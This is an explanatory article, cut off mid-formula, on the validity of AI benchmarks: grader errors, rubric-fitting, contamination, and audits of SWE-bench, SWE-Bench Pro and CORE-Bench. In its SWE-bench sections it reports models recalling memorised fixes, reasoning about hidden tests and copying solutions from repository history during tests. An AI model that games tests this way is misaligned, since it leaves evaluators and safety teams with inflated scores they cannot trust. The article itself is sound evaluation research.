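# Benchmark Brittleness and Rubric-Fitting: When AI Test Scores Are Mistaken for Understanding

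## What benchmark scores and rubrics measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Most current benchmarks test language models, which are programs that produce text after training on very large amounts of it. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when buyers compared computers by running the same program on each, and to the speech-recognition and translation tests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored from the 1980s. Those early language tests were narrow and directly measured the task the sponsor wanted done, such as transcribing speech. People now often use benchmark scores to support much wider claims, such as that a model can reason or that it understands language, even though nobody can observe reasoning directly.

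Psychologists faced the same difficulty with tests of personality and intelligence. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the name "construct validity" to the degree to which a test measures the quality its makers say it measures. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out that AI benchmarks, unlike rulers and scales, measure abstract qualities indirectly and have no settled unit.

### From an ability to a number

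*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics word problems, into the ability being tested (multi-step mathematical reasoning), the tasks (the word problems) and the scoring rule (an exact match). A model writes an answer to each problem, and the grader, which is whatever decides if an answer earns credit, checks it. Here the grader is a program that compares the final number with a stored one, and the score is the share of matches. Somebody then concludes from the score that the model is good at mathematical reasoning. This conclusion is a capability estimate, a claim about what a model can do that is inferred from test results, and it depends on every step before it.

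The tasks may sample the ability badly. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that suit arithmetic by hand, so a model's score would not predict how well it handles large numbers. Tasks can also contain clues to their answers. The Winograd Schema Challenge asks which of two nouns a pronoun refers to, on the theory that answering requires common sense. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that in 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they made no sense. RoBERTa, a language model, had in some cases scored above 80% on the originals. It still chose the right noun at least 60% of the time on the altered sentences, where guessing gives 50%, so some of its earlier success had come from word associations.

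A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, instructions and limits during a test. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather build the calculator into the benchmark, since otherwise a difference in set-up can be mistaken for a difference in ability. Such errors often make a model look less capable than it is. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers learn little about what a model could do if they use a prompt that suits it badly.

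A benchmark score also depends on how the marks are combined. Suppose a model solves each problem in a set on one attempt in five, independently. Its average score is 20%, but if the rule gives credit when any of five attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$). Both figures are correct, but the first measures how often the model succeeds, while the second measures what it can achieve with retries and someone to pick out a successful attempt.

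A benchmark's name can mislead people at the last step, when they infer an ability from a score. Ananya quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's remark that beating humans on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A system can therefore score low and still have the capability, and a few successes don't establish that it does. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that applying even a sound estimate to the workplace requires separate evidence.

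### Programs, judge models and experts

There are three kinds of grader. The cheapest is a program, which either compares an answer with a stored one or, for computer code, runs the code against a set of tests, as SWE-bench does with software repairs. Programs are fast and treat every model alike, but they are literal. If the stored answer is "0.5" and the program has no rule for fractions, it will reject "1/2". Denying credit to an answer that deserves it is called a false fail, and giving credit to one that doesn't is called a false pass.

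Essays and advice have no single correct answer, so testers increasingly use a judge model, a language model that grades another model's answers. Judge models cost much less than human graders and often agree with them. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites agreement above 80% with human preferences on general chat. It also lists known faults, including that judges favour text they produced and that the order of two answers affects how they compare them. Two small judges it describes gave highly repeatable marks that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

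An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge model is too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, a judge model and human raters marked the same answers from GPT-4o and agreed on 88.3% of them. By the human raters' marks, the judge wrongly passed 0.9% of all answers and wrongly failed 10.8%, so it scored GPT-4o at 62% correct when the humans scored it at 72%. The judge tended to reject answers that were factually consistent but underspecified. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), however, cites a comparison in which judge models tended to be more lenient than human exam graders. Testers therefore have to check the direction of a judge's errors for each use.

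Human experts remain the usual standard, though they are slow and expensive and they disagree with one another. *BenGER* (2026) compared a judge model with human reviewers on answers to German law exams. The judge came within 0.01 points of the reviewers' average, well inside the spread among the reviewers. But on whether the legal result was correct, the correlation between judge and humans was 0.76 for solutions written by people and 0.62 for solutions written by models. The lower correlation matters more for a benchmark, where the judge grades solutions written by models.

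Experts and judge models usually score open-ended work against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. HealthBench does this for medical advice. Rubrics make scoring more uniform, but they also allow rubric-fitting, which means meeting the criteria without having the ability they are meant to indicate. If a medical rubric gives points for telling the patient to seek help should symptoms get worse, a model can collect those points by ending every reply with that sentence, whatever the patient asked. The criterion is reasonable, because a good clinician would say the same thing, but it can't distinguish clinical judgment from a habit of adding the sentence.

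NAAIMES also warns that testers who automate grading drift towards abilities that a machine can score easily, and end up measuring a convenient proxy instead of what they cared about. The guide asks evaluators to treat automation as a deliberate design decision and to check the grader against human judgements on a representative sample.

### What a grader can miss

A word problem might omit a train's speed by mistake but have a stored answer of 90 minutes. If one model assumes a speed and arrives at 90, an exact-match grader gives it full marks. If another points out that the speed is missing and asks for it, the grader gives it nothing, though most teachers would prefer its reply. The grader also gives no credit for recognising other faults in a task, such as a wrong stored answer. It treats "90, but I am not sure" the same as "90", and it has no separate score for abstention, where a model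 declines to answer or says that it doesn't know.

Revision of an earlier step is harder to handle. It is useful for a model to catch and correct its own mistake, but a program that checks only the last line can't distinguish the resulting answer from a lucky one. When the computer scientist Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked the working of GPT-4 and older models on multiplication, they found that some final answers were right although the intermediate steps were completely wrong, Ananya reports. Whether a grader should reward any of these signals depends on the ability being tested. For example, a test of medical advice needs to take doubt into account, while a test of arithmetic speed can reasonably ignore it.

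Other errors arise before grading. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because benchmarks are on public web pages and developers train models on web data. Bean and colleagues note that scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new questions like those in GSM8K, which they consider a likely sign of contamination. They also describe a slower process in which a field keeps the techniques that happen to do well on a popular benchmark, until its methods are fitted to that benchmark.

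Brittleness is a large change in score after a change to the test that should not matter. Ananya mentions a trial of 11 language models in which reordering the options in a multiple-choice benchmark could affect performance. Designers of human exams seldom ask the same question in several phrasings, because they expect a student who can answer one to answer the others. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) argues that AI testing has inherited such assumptions from human testing, and that they don't hold for models.

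### Precision and validity

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats such questions as a random draw from an endless supply of similar ones. For right-or-wrong scoring, with $\bar{s}$ the share correct and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 0.0126$$

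The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from about 77.5% to 82.5%. With 10,000 questions, it would extend less than one point on either side.

The formula does not depend on what the questions are about. The interval around 80% would be just as narrow if a giveaway word revealed the answers to half of them. Miller states that the method does not assess the merits of any particular test.

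The formula also leaves out the grader's errors. In *Beyond Case Law* the judge rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted and accepted about 3% of those that humans rejected. If a judge with the same error rates graded a model whose true score was 80%, the expected score would be $0.8 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.032$, or about 68.6%. On 1,000 questions the interval would run from roughly 65.8% to 71.5%, well below the true score. More questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds them into the estimate, but most existing pipelines either take the judge's marks as the truth or apply rules of thumb. The correction doesn't fix badly chosen questions.

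Questions about the same passage of text are not independent, and accounting for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in Miller's calculations. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy across the wider universe of similar ones, and finds that two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Even the second measure covers only similar questions, so a claim about "mathematical reasoning" needs another kind of evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one such kind, which is that scores on different mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together, in a pattern that distinguishes mathematics from other abilities.

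### A working sense of understanding

When judging test results, we can define understanding fairly modestly as an ability that holds across changes of wording and task, and that includes noticing when a concept or method does not apply. Someone who understands percentages can work out a discount however the shop phrases it, and will refuse to average two percentages of different totals as if the totals were equal.

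The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts understanding with knowledge, which can consist of isolated facts. A person can know that it is raining without knowing why. Understanding involves grasping connections and, on some accounts, how things would have gone had circumstances differed. Varying a question is a way to probe for those connections using only the answers, though it doesn't settle the philosophical debate about what understanding is.

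Some philosophers think outward behavior is the wrong place to look for understanding. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) objects that a record of past performance, however varied, leaves out the internal basis of that performance. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that research on models' inner workings makes it increasingly untenable to claim that they merely imitate, though the mechanisms it uncovers differ from human ones. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, quoted in *Beyond World Models* (2025), said in 2023 that there was no widely agreed scientific test of real understanding, but he was still comfortable saying that language models understand the world to some extent. A model could meet the working standard without settling that dispute.

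### The review of 445 benchmarks

Raji and colleagues argued in 2021 that benchmarks of "general" ability are in fact finite and specific. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world but holds arbitrary collections, such as a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall. One of their two main examples is GLUE, a set of language tasks that its makers presented as a test of general language understanding. The makers started from 30 proposals gathered in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file formats. They didn't base the choice on a theory of what understanding language requires, and the result neglected skills such as handling negation properly. Raji and colleagues don't think that more tasks would help. They would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined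 jobs and study broader abilities by other means, including error analysis and systematic test suites.

Their position paper drew on a few prominent cases. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles, selected from 46,114 published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut the pool to 2,189, and screening with a language model left 522. Then 29 expert reviewers made the final selection and answered a fixed list of questions about each article.

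Exact matching was the most common scoring method, used at least in part by 81.3% of the benchmarks, while 17.1% used judge models and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4%, a generous count because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

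The reviewers drew eight recommendations from this. Designers should define the ability, measure only that ability, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any reused data. They should also prepare for contamination, use statistics to compare models, analyse errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean reports one academic's comment that these are well-known practices for a valid scientific paper, applied to AI.

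The percentages are less precise than their decimal places make them look, because two people who independently coded 46 of the articles agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything after 2024.

Raji also co-authored the review by Bean and colleagues, which is more optimistic than the 2021 paper. Bean and colleagues think a careful benchmark might measure an abstract ability, and they try to explain how. They judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics questions, though contamination has probably inflated its scores over the years. They find the scores much less clear as evidence of "logical reasoning".

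## SWE-bench: coding tests that rejected good fixes and accepted poor ones

Fewer than one in ten of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. SWE-bench, which Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released in 2023, does use them. A model receives a bug report from a real software project and has to repair the code, and a program checks the repair. This is much closer to a programmer's job than a school word problem is, and AI companies came to treat one version of SWE-bench as the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI has since audited that version and its successor, and maintainers of some of the projects have reviewed repairs that passed. Between them, they found that the tests had rejected some good repairs and accepted some poor ones.

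### From a bug report to a hidden test

The tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss it. A user describes a problem with a project in a post called an issue. A contributor then submits a set of edits, called a patch, in a pull request, and usually adds unit tests, which are short programs that run part of the code and check the result. If the project's maintainers approve, they merge the patch into the code. Jimenez and colleagues collected merged pull requests from 12 open-source Python projects, along with the issues those requests resolved.

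OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the grading. The model sees the issue and the code as it stood before the human repair, but not the tests. After the model edits the files, the harness runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and passed after the human repair, so a patch that passes them should have fixed the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the repair, and they catch damage to the rest of the project. A patch must pass every test in both sets to earn credit.

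But contributors wrote these tests to check one particular repair, often after a discussion that the model can't read. In one issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user points out that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The contributors decided to retire the setting, and the hidden test passes only if the code gives a deprecation warning in the exact words they chose. The issue doesn't mention a warning. A model that made the setting work as the user expected would fail.

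### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI was interested in SWE-bench partly for safety reasons. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities, treated unaided software engineering as one sign of risky autonomy. A test that rejects good patches makes a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task separately, and a severe rating from any of them was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid patches. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. It released 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

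GPT-4o's best score with an open-source harness rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. To check whether this was only because the remaining tasks were easier, OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a developer would need for each and compared scores within each group. Scores rose within the groups too, most clearly among the shorter tasks. Models had apparently been losing points on the original benchmark because some of its tasks were close to impossible.

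In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed the new version for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. OpenAI's developers had estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the tasks and 15 minutes to an hour for another 52%. Nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain concluded that a near-perfect score would be strong evidence that a model can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects, which is only a small part of what software engineers do.

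They also found that the harness could matter as much as the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scored 62.3% in one set-up and 70.2% in a custom one. Companies also ran different sets of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489, because some tasks would not run reliably. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 and calculates that this could change a score by at most 3.2 points.

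### The February 2026 audit

The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. They judged that 59.4% of the tasks had material flaws that would make them extremely difficult or impossible for even the best model or programmer.

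The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test so narrow that it enforced details of the human fix that the issue didn't ask for. For example, one issue asks for diagrams made by Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show the types that programmers have written into their code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the human contributor happened to create. Any patch without a function of that name fails as soon as the tests load, even if its diagrams are correct.

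In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking behavior the task description didn't mention. For example, a contributor to SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three bugs in one function with a single pull request. The task description covers only one of the bugs, but the tests cover all three, so models often fixed the described bug and still failed. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI's percentages are shares of the 138 audited tasks. As a share of the whole benchmark, the flawed tasks come to

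$$\frac{0.594 \times 138}{500} \approx \frac{82}{500} = 16.4\%$$

This is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. OpenAI's o3 model solved those tasks consistently, so their tests must accept some good patches, but the tests may still reject others or accept bad ones.

Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%. They started from 85 tasks that none of the five leading entries on the SWE-bench leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand and found 14 invalid. If the same rate (35%) holds for all the unsolved tasks, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for the tasks that only one or two entries had solved, the figure rises to 10%.

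OpenAI's pool was larger, and its reviewers also found flaws in a larger share of it. Chance explains little of the difference between 35% and 59.4%, because the 95% interval around 14 in 40 runs from about 20% to 50%. Brand and Denain judged tasks very strictly because they wanted an upper bound, so leniency doesn't explain the difference either. OpenAI's reviewers may have caught more flaws because six or more engineers checked each task. Brand and Denain also assumed in effect that a task was sound if three or more entries had solved it. That assumption is weak if models can solve a flawed task by remembering the answer. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the same page still quotes the 5–10% estimate.

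### Fixes that models remembered

OpenAI warned of likely contamination when it launched SWE-bench Verified. The first clear sign of it in the company's own models came when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter may have been added around Django 4.1 or 4.2, which matches the project's release notes. It also wrote that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

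OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, each from a different company, had memorized about every task in the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the task, its solution and 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. A judge model rated how much detail came out, a second check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and staff read the strongest cases. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the issue and the corrected line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 needed only a fragment of the issue to reproduce the condition that the human contributor had added.

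OpenAI published these as examples and didn't count how many tasks each model remembered. They came from persistent questioning, so they show that the models could recall the fixes but not how often they did so in an ordinary test. The Django case is better evidence of recall in ordinary tests, because nobody had prompted GPT-5.2 to remember anything.

Contamination makes the narrow tests worse. A model that works only from the Pylint issue is unlikely to guess the name `get_annotation`, so it will probably fail a test that a model that has seen the human fix may pass. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without knowing the fixes, a model that didn't know them could score at most 83.6%, and the top score was already 80.9%. OpenAI concluded that further gains would increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended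 SWE-Bench Pro instead.

### SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI introduced SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025 with 1,865 longer tasks, according to the software company Tessl. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a public part with 731 tasks in four programming languages. When OpenAI questioned models, it found that they had memorized some material from this benchmark too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete human patch.

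OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026, when it published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. For the audit, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Agents, which are models that work through a job step by step with tools, then investigated each flagged task inside its own code repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

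The audit sorted the faults into four kinds:

- Some tests are too strict and enforce details that the instructions leave open.
- Some instructions omit requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a reader couldn't reasonably infer.
- Some tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- Some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

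The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions specify a single space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than either figure.

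The audit also casts doubt on the top score. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones can contribute at most 70 points, even for a model that solves every one of them. A score of 80.3% must therefore include at least

$$80.3 - (100 - 30) = 10.3$$

points from broken tasks. With the agents' count of broken tasks the minimum is 7.7 points, and with the engineers' count it is 14.4. The true contribution is larger if the model failed any sound task.

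A model may deserve its pass on a broken task. It may correctly guess an unstated requirement, or write a full solution where the tests would have accepted half of one. But tests that check too little can't account for all of these points. Even if the model passed every task with that as its main fault, 3.6 points would remain on the agents' figures and 5 on the engineers'. Those points came from tasks where the fault should have made passing harder, so the model must have guessed well, remembered the fix or found it somewhere.

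The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the correct solution from the project's history of changes, which was available to them during the test. Evaluators can prevent this by deleting the later history before the test, as Epoch AI does when it runs SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI also blocks access to the internet.

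Datacurve, which makes a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, had published an outside check of the graders in May. It drew 30 SWE-Bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations on each three times, and had a judge model decide whether each patch solved the problem. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the hidden tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE. Datacurve had an obvious interest in that comparison, and judge models also make errors, but the random sample fills a gap in OpenAI's audit, which covered only tasks that looked suspicious. The section on the ImageNet retest discusses whether differences of a few points on such a benchmark still rank coding agents correctly.

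### What maintainers thought of passing patches

A patch can pass sound tests and still be one that no project would want. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, published a study in which four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's issues. Most of the patches had passed the hidden tests. They came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub as they normally would, without knowing who had written each patch, and said whether they would merge it and why.

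The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. All had been merged years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR attributed this partly to subjective judgement about final details, since the maintainers rated most of the human patches close to acceptable. It used 68% as the human baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

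After this adjustment, scores from the hidden tests were still an average of 24.2 percentage points higher than those from the maintainers (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

The reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the tests varied in seriousness. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, and these are false passes by any standard. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Such a patch deserves credit if the score is meant to show that the model can fix the bug, but not if it is meant to show that a maintainer could hand over the job.

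METR also converted the scores into task lengths, using estimates of how long each task would take a person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks of about 50 minutes when judged by the hidden tests, but only on tasks of about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. METR is more confident in the direction of this difference than in its size, because SWE-bench has too few long tasks to estimate the size precisely.

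The study had few reviewers, so one person's standards could have moved the average a good deal. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, which had two reviewers, and 43.1 for pytest, which had one. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models, but each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, and it does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. It also lists as limitations the single harness, the age of the issues, the absence of the automatic checks that maintainers usually rely on, and the chance that reviewers recognised the human patches.

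The models are also old now. METR found weak evidence that scores were improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but it was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release.

The nearest thing to a follow-up is a benchmark called FrontierCode. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) cite METR's findings as a reason for building it. They work at Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for their own projects and specified what a patch would need before they would merge it. Each task has a rubric, checked partly by programs and partly by a judge model. A patch scores zero if it fails any criterion that the maintainers class as a blocker (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*).

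FrontierCode deals with the `get_annotation` problem by having a language model adjust the tests to fit whatever names a patch uses, but it can be strict in other ways. One task requires a program to print every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the ordinary output command for the rest. The printed text was the same, but the patch failed because the maintainer's blocker required the new function throughout. The rule is reasonable, since the two commands might one day send text to different places. Still, a different maintainer might have accepted the patch.

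In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. By October, the top score on the 100 hardest tasks had reached 54.6 on a revised version of the benchmark, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main*. Newer models are evidently getting better at meeting maintainers' written standards. But Cognition chose hard tasks and did not compare ordinary test results with maintainers' decisions on the same patches, so its scores can't show whether METR's 24-point gap has narrowed.

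### One false fail in 27 issues

METR's main calculation assumes that maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding, published a month earlier, that 59.4% of the tasks it audited had serious flaws.

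Most of the difference comes from how OpenAI and METR chose what to examine. OpenAI looked for problems in tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed. METR took its 31 patches from a pilot and a later check, and did not choose them at random. METR also included some models much weaker than o3, whose patches would often have failed even a fair test because they were wrong.

The two also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a task's tests would reject correct solutions in general, while METR's maintainers asked whether they would merge one particular patch that had failed. A patch can be bad even if the test that rejected it was unfair. The maintainers were also stricter, given that they rejected nearly a third of the human patches, so fewer of the patches that failed the tests would count as valid.

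METR's sample of 27 issues was also very small. Even if METR had drawn them at random, one false fail in 27 would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 19%. The check therefore gives little assurance that false fails are rare across the benchmark.

More good patches wrongly failed by the tests would shrink METR's gap, but probably not close it. If the tests had wrongly failed every model on 16.4% of METR's issues, and maintainers would have accepted those patches as readily as human ones, the adjusted maintainer scores would rise by 16.4 points and the gap would fall from 24.2 points to about 8. This case is extreme because it assumes that every model wrote a good patch for every flawed task, but 16.4% is only the minimum share of flawed tasks in the benchmark.

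False fails and false passes can also partly cancel out in a model's total score. A model might lose ten points to unfair tests and gain ten from patches that no maintainer would accept. Its score would look right but still mislead anyone who wanted to know which problems the model can solve.

### Audit trails and safety decisions

OpenAI states that benchmark results like these inform its decisions about deployment and safety, and that flawed results can misrepresent a safety case, a developer's argument that a model is safe enough to release. A company that buys a coding tool loses money if the score is too high, but a safety team watching for dangerous autonomy worries more about a score that is too low, because the team may not notice that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI cleaned up SWE-bench for this reason.

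In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Publishers would include with each score a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publishers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, publishers would also report a separate score for that part.

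Ganhotra points out that OpenAI announced the results of its two 2026 audits but did not publish its verdict on each task. The calculation for SWE-Bench Pro above therefore gives only a minimum. With those verdicts, anyone could recompute the 80.3% score on the sound tasks alone. Companies also tend to disclose problems in small print. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it put an asterisk beside the SWE-Bench Pro score to say that labs had seen evidence of memorisation. Anthropic noted in the release of Claude Opus 4.7 that its screens had flagged some problems in three SWE-bench versions, and both companies continued to report the scores.

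SWE-bench Verified included at least 82 flawed tasks, even though OpenAI published its developers' ratings for all the tasks they had checked in 2024, along with the instructions they had followed. The published ratings did let others check the work, and Brand and Denain used them to show how short most of the tasks were.

Publishing more detail also has a drawback, because a public list of the function names that hidden tests require would help the next generation of models pass them. OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experts write privately, and Lu and colleagues don't plan to release FrontierCode's tasks, but outsiders can't check a private test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)", and Ganhotra notes that it disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contains or how anyone vetted it. The proposed rule would cover internal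 benchmarks too. A company could meet part of it without revealing any tasks, for instance by reporting how many tasks its reviewers rejected and how often they disagreed.

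## CORE-Bench and tau-bench: agent graders that misread answers

SWE-bench's hidden tests run the code a model wrote, but benchmarks for other kinds of work often check something simpler. CORE-Bench checks the numbers an agent reports after re-running a scientific study, and tau-bench mainly checks a company's database after an agent has served a customer. Researchers have found that both graders rejected some good work. On tau-bench, an agent could also pass more than a third of the airline tasks without doing anything.

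### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

CORE-Bench gives an agent the code and data from a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. At the hardest of its three levels, described in *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent has to set up the code, run it and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's makers run a leaderboard at Princeton University, where they test every model in the same harness, CORE-Agent. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, scored 42% there.

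Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose to 95% within about a week. Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, explains that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had run the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, and had found errors in the grading. Kapoor's team spent three days checking both. Switching to Claude Code raised the score from 42% to 78%, and correcting the grading raised it to 95%.

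The harness accounts for 36 of the 53 points, though the split is not exact, because Kapoor compared the harnesses under the old grading and the CORE-Agent run might also have scored higher under the corrected grading. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) describes the same case but lists the grading faults first and doesn't separate the two effects, so readers could easily conclude that the grader was the main problem.

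The harness did not affect all models alike. Before any regrading, the scores were:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |

Opus 4.1 was the best of the four models in one harness and the worst in the other. Kapoor is unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. His team had built a standard harness so that score differences would come from the models, but he now doubts that one harness can suit them all. Although 42% was a fair score for Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent, it was a poor estimate of the model's ability.

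The grading errors affected nine tasks. Kapoor's team removed one because the paper's code downloads a dataset from a web address that no longer works. On the other eight, the team read Opus 4.5's answers and judged all of them correct. Some of those questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. Others failed because of how the benchmark handled small numerical differences. Its makers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual formula gives

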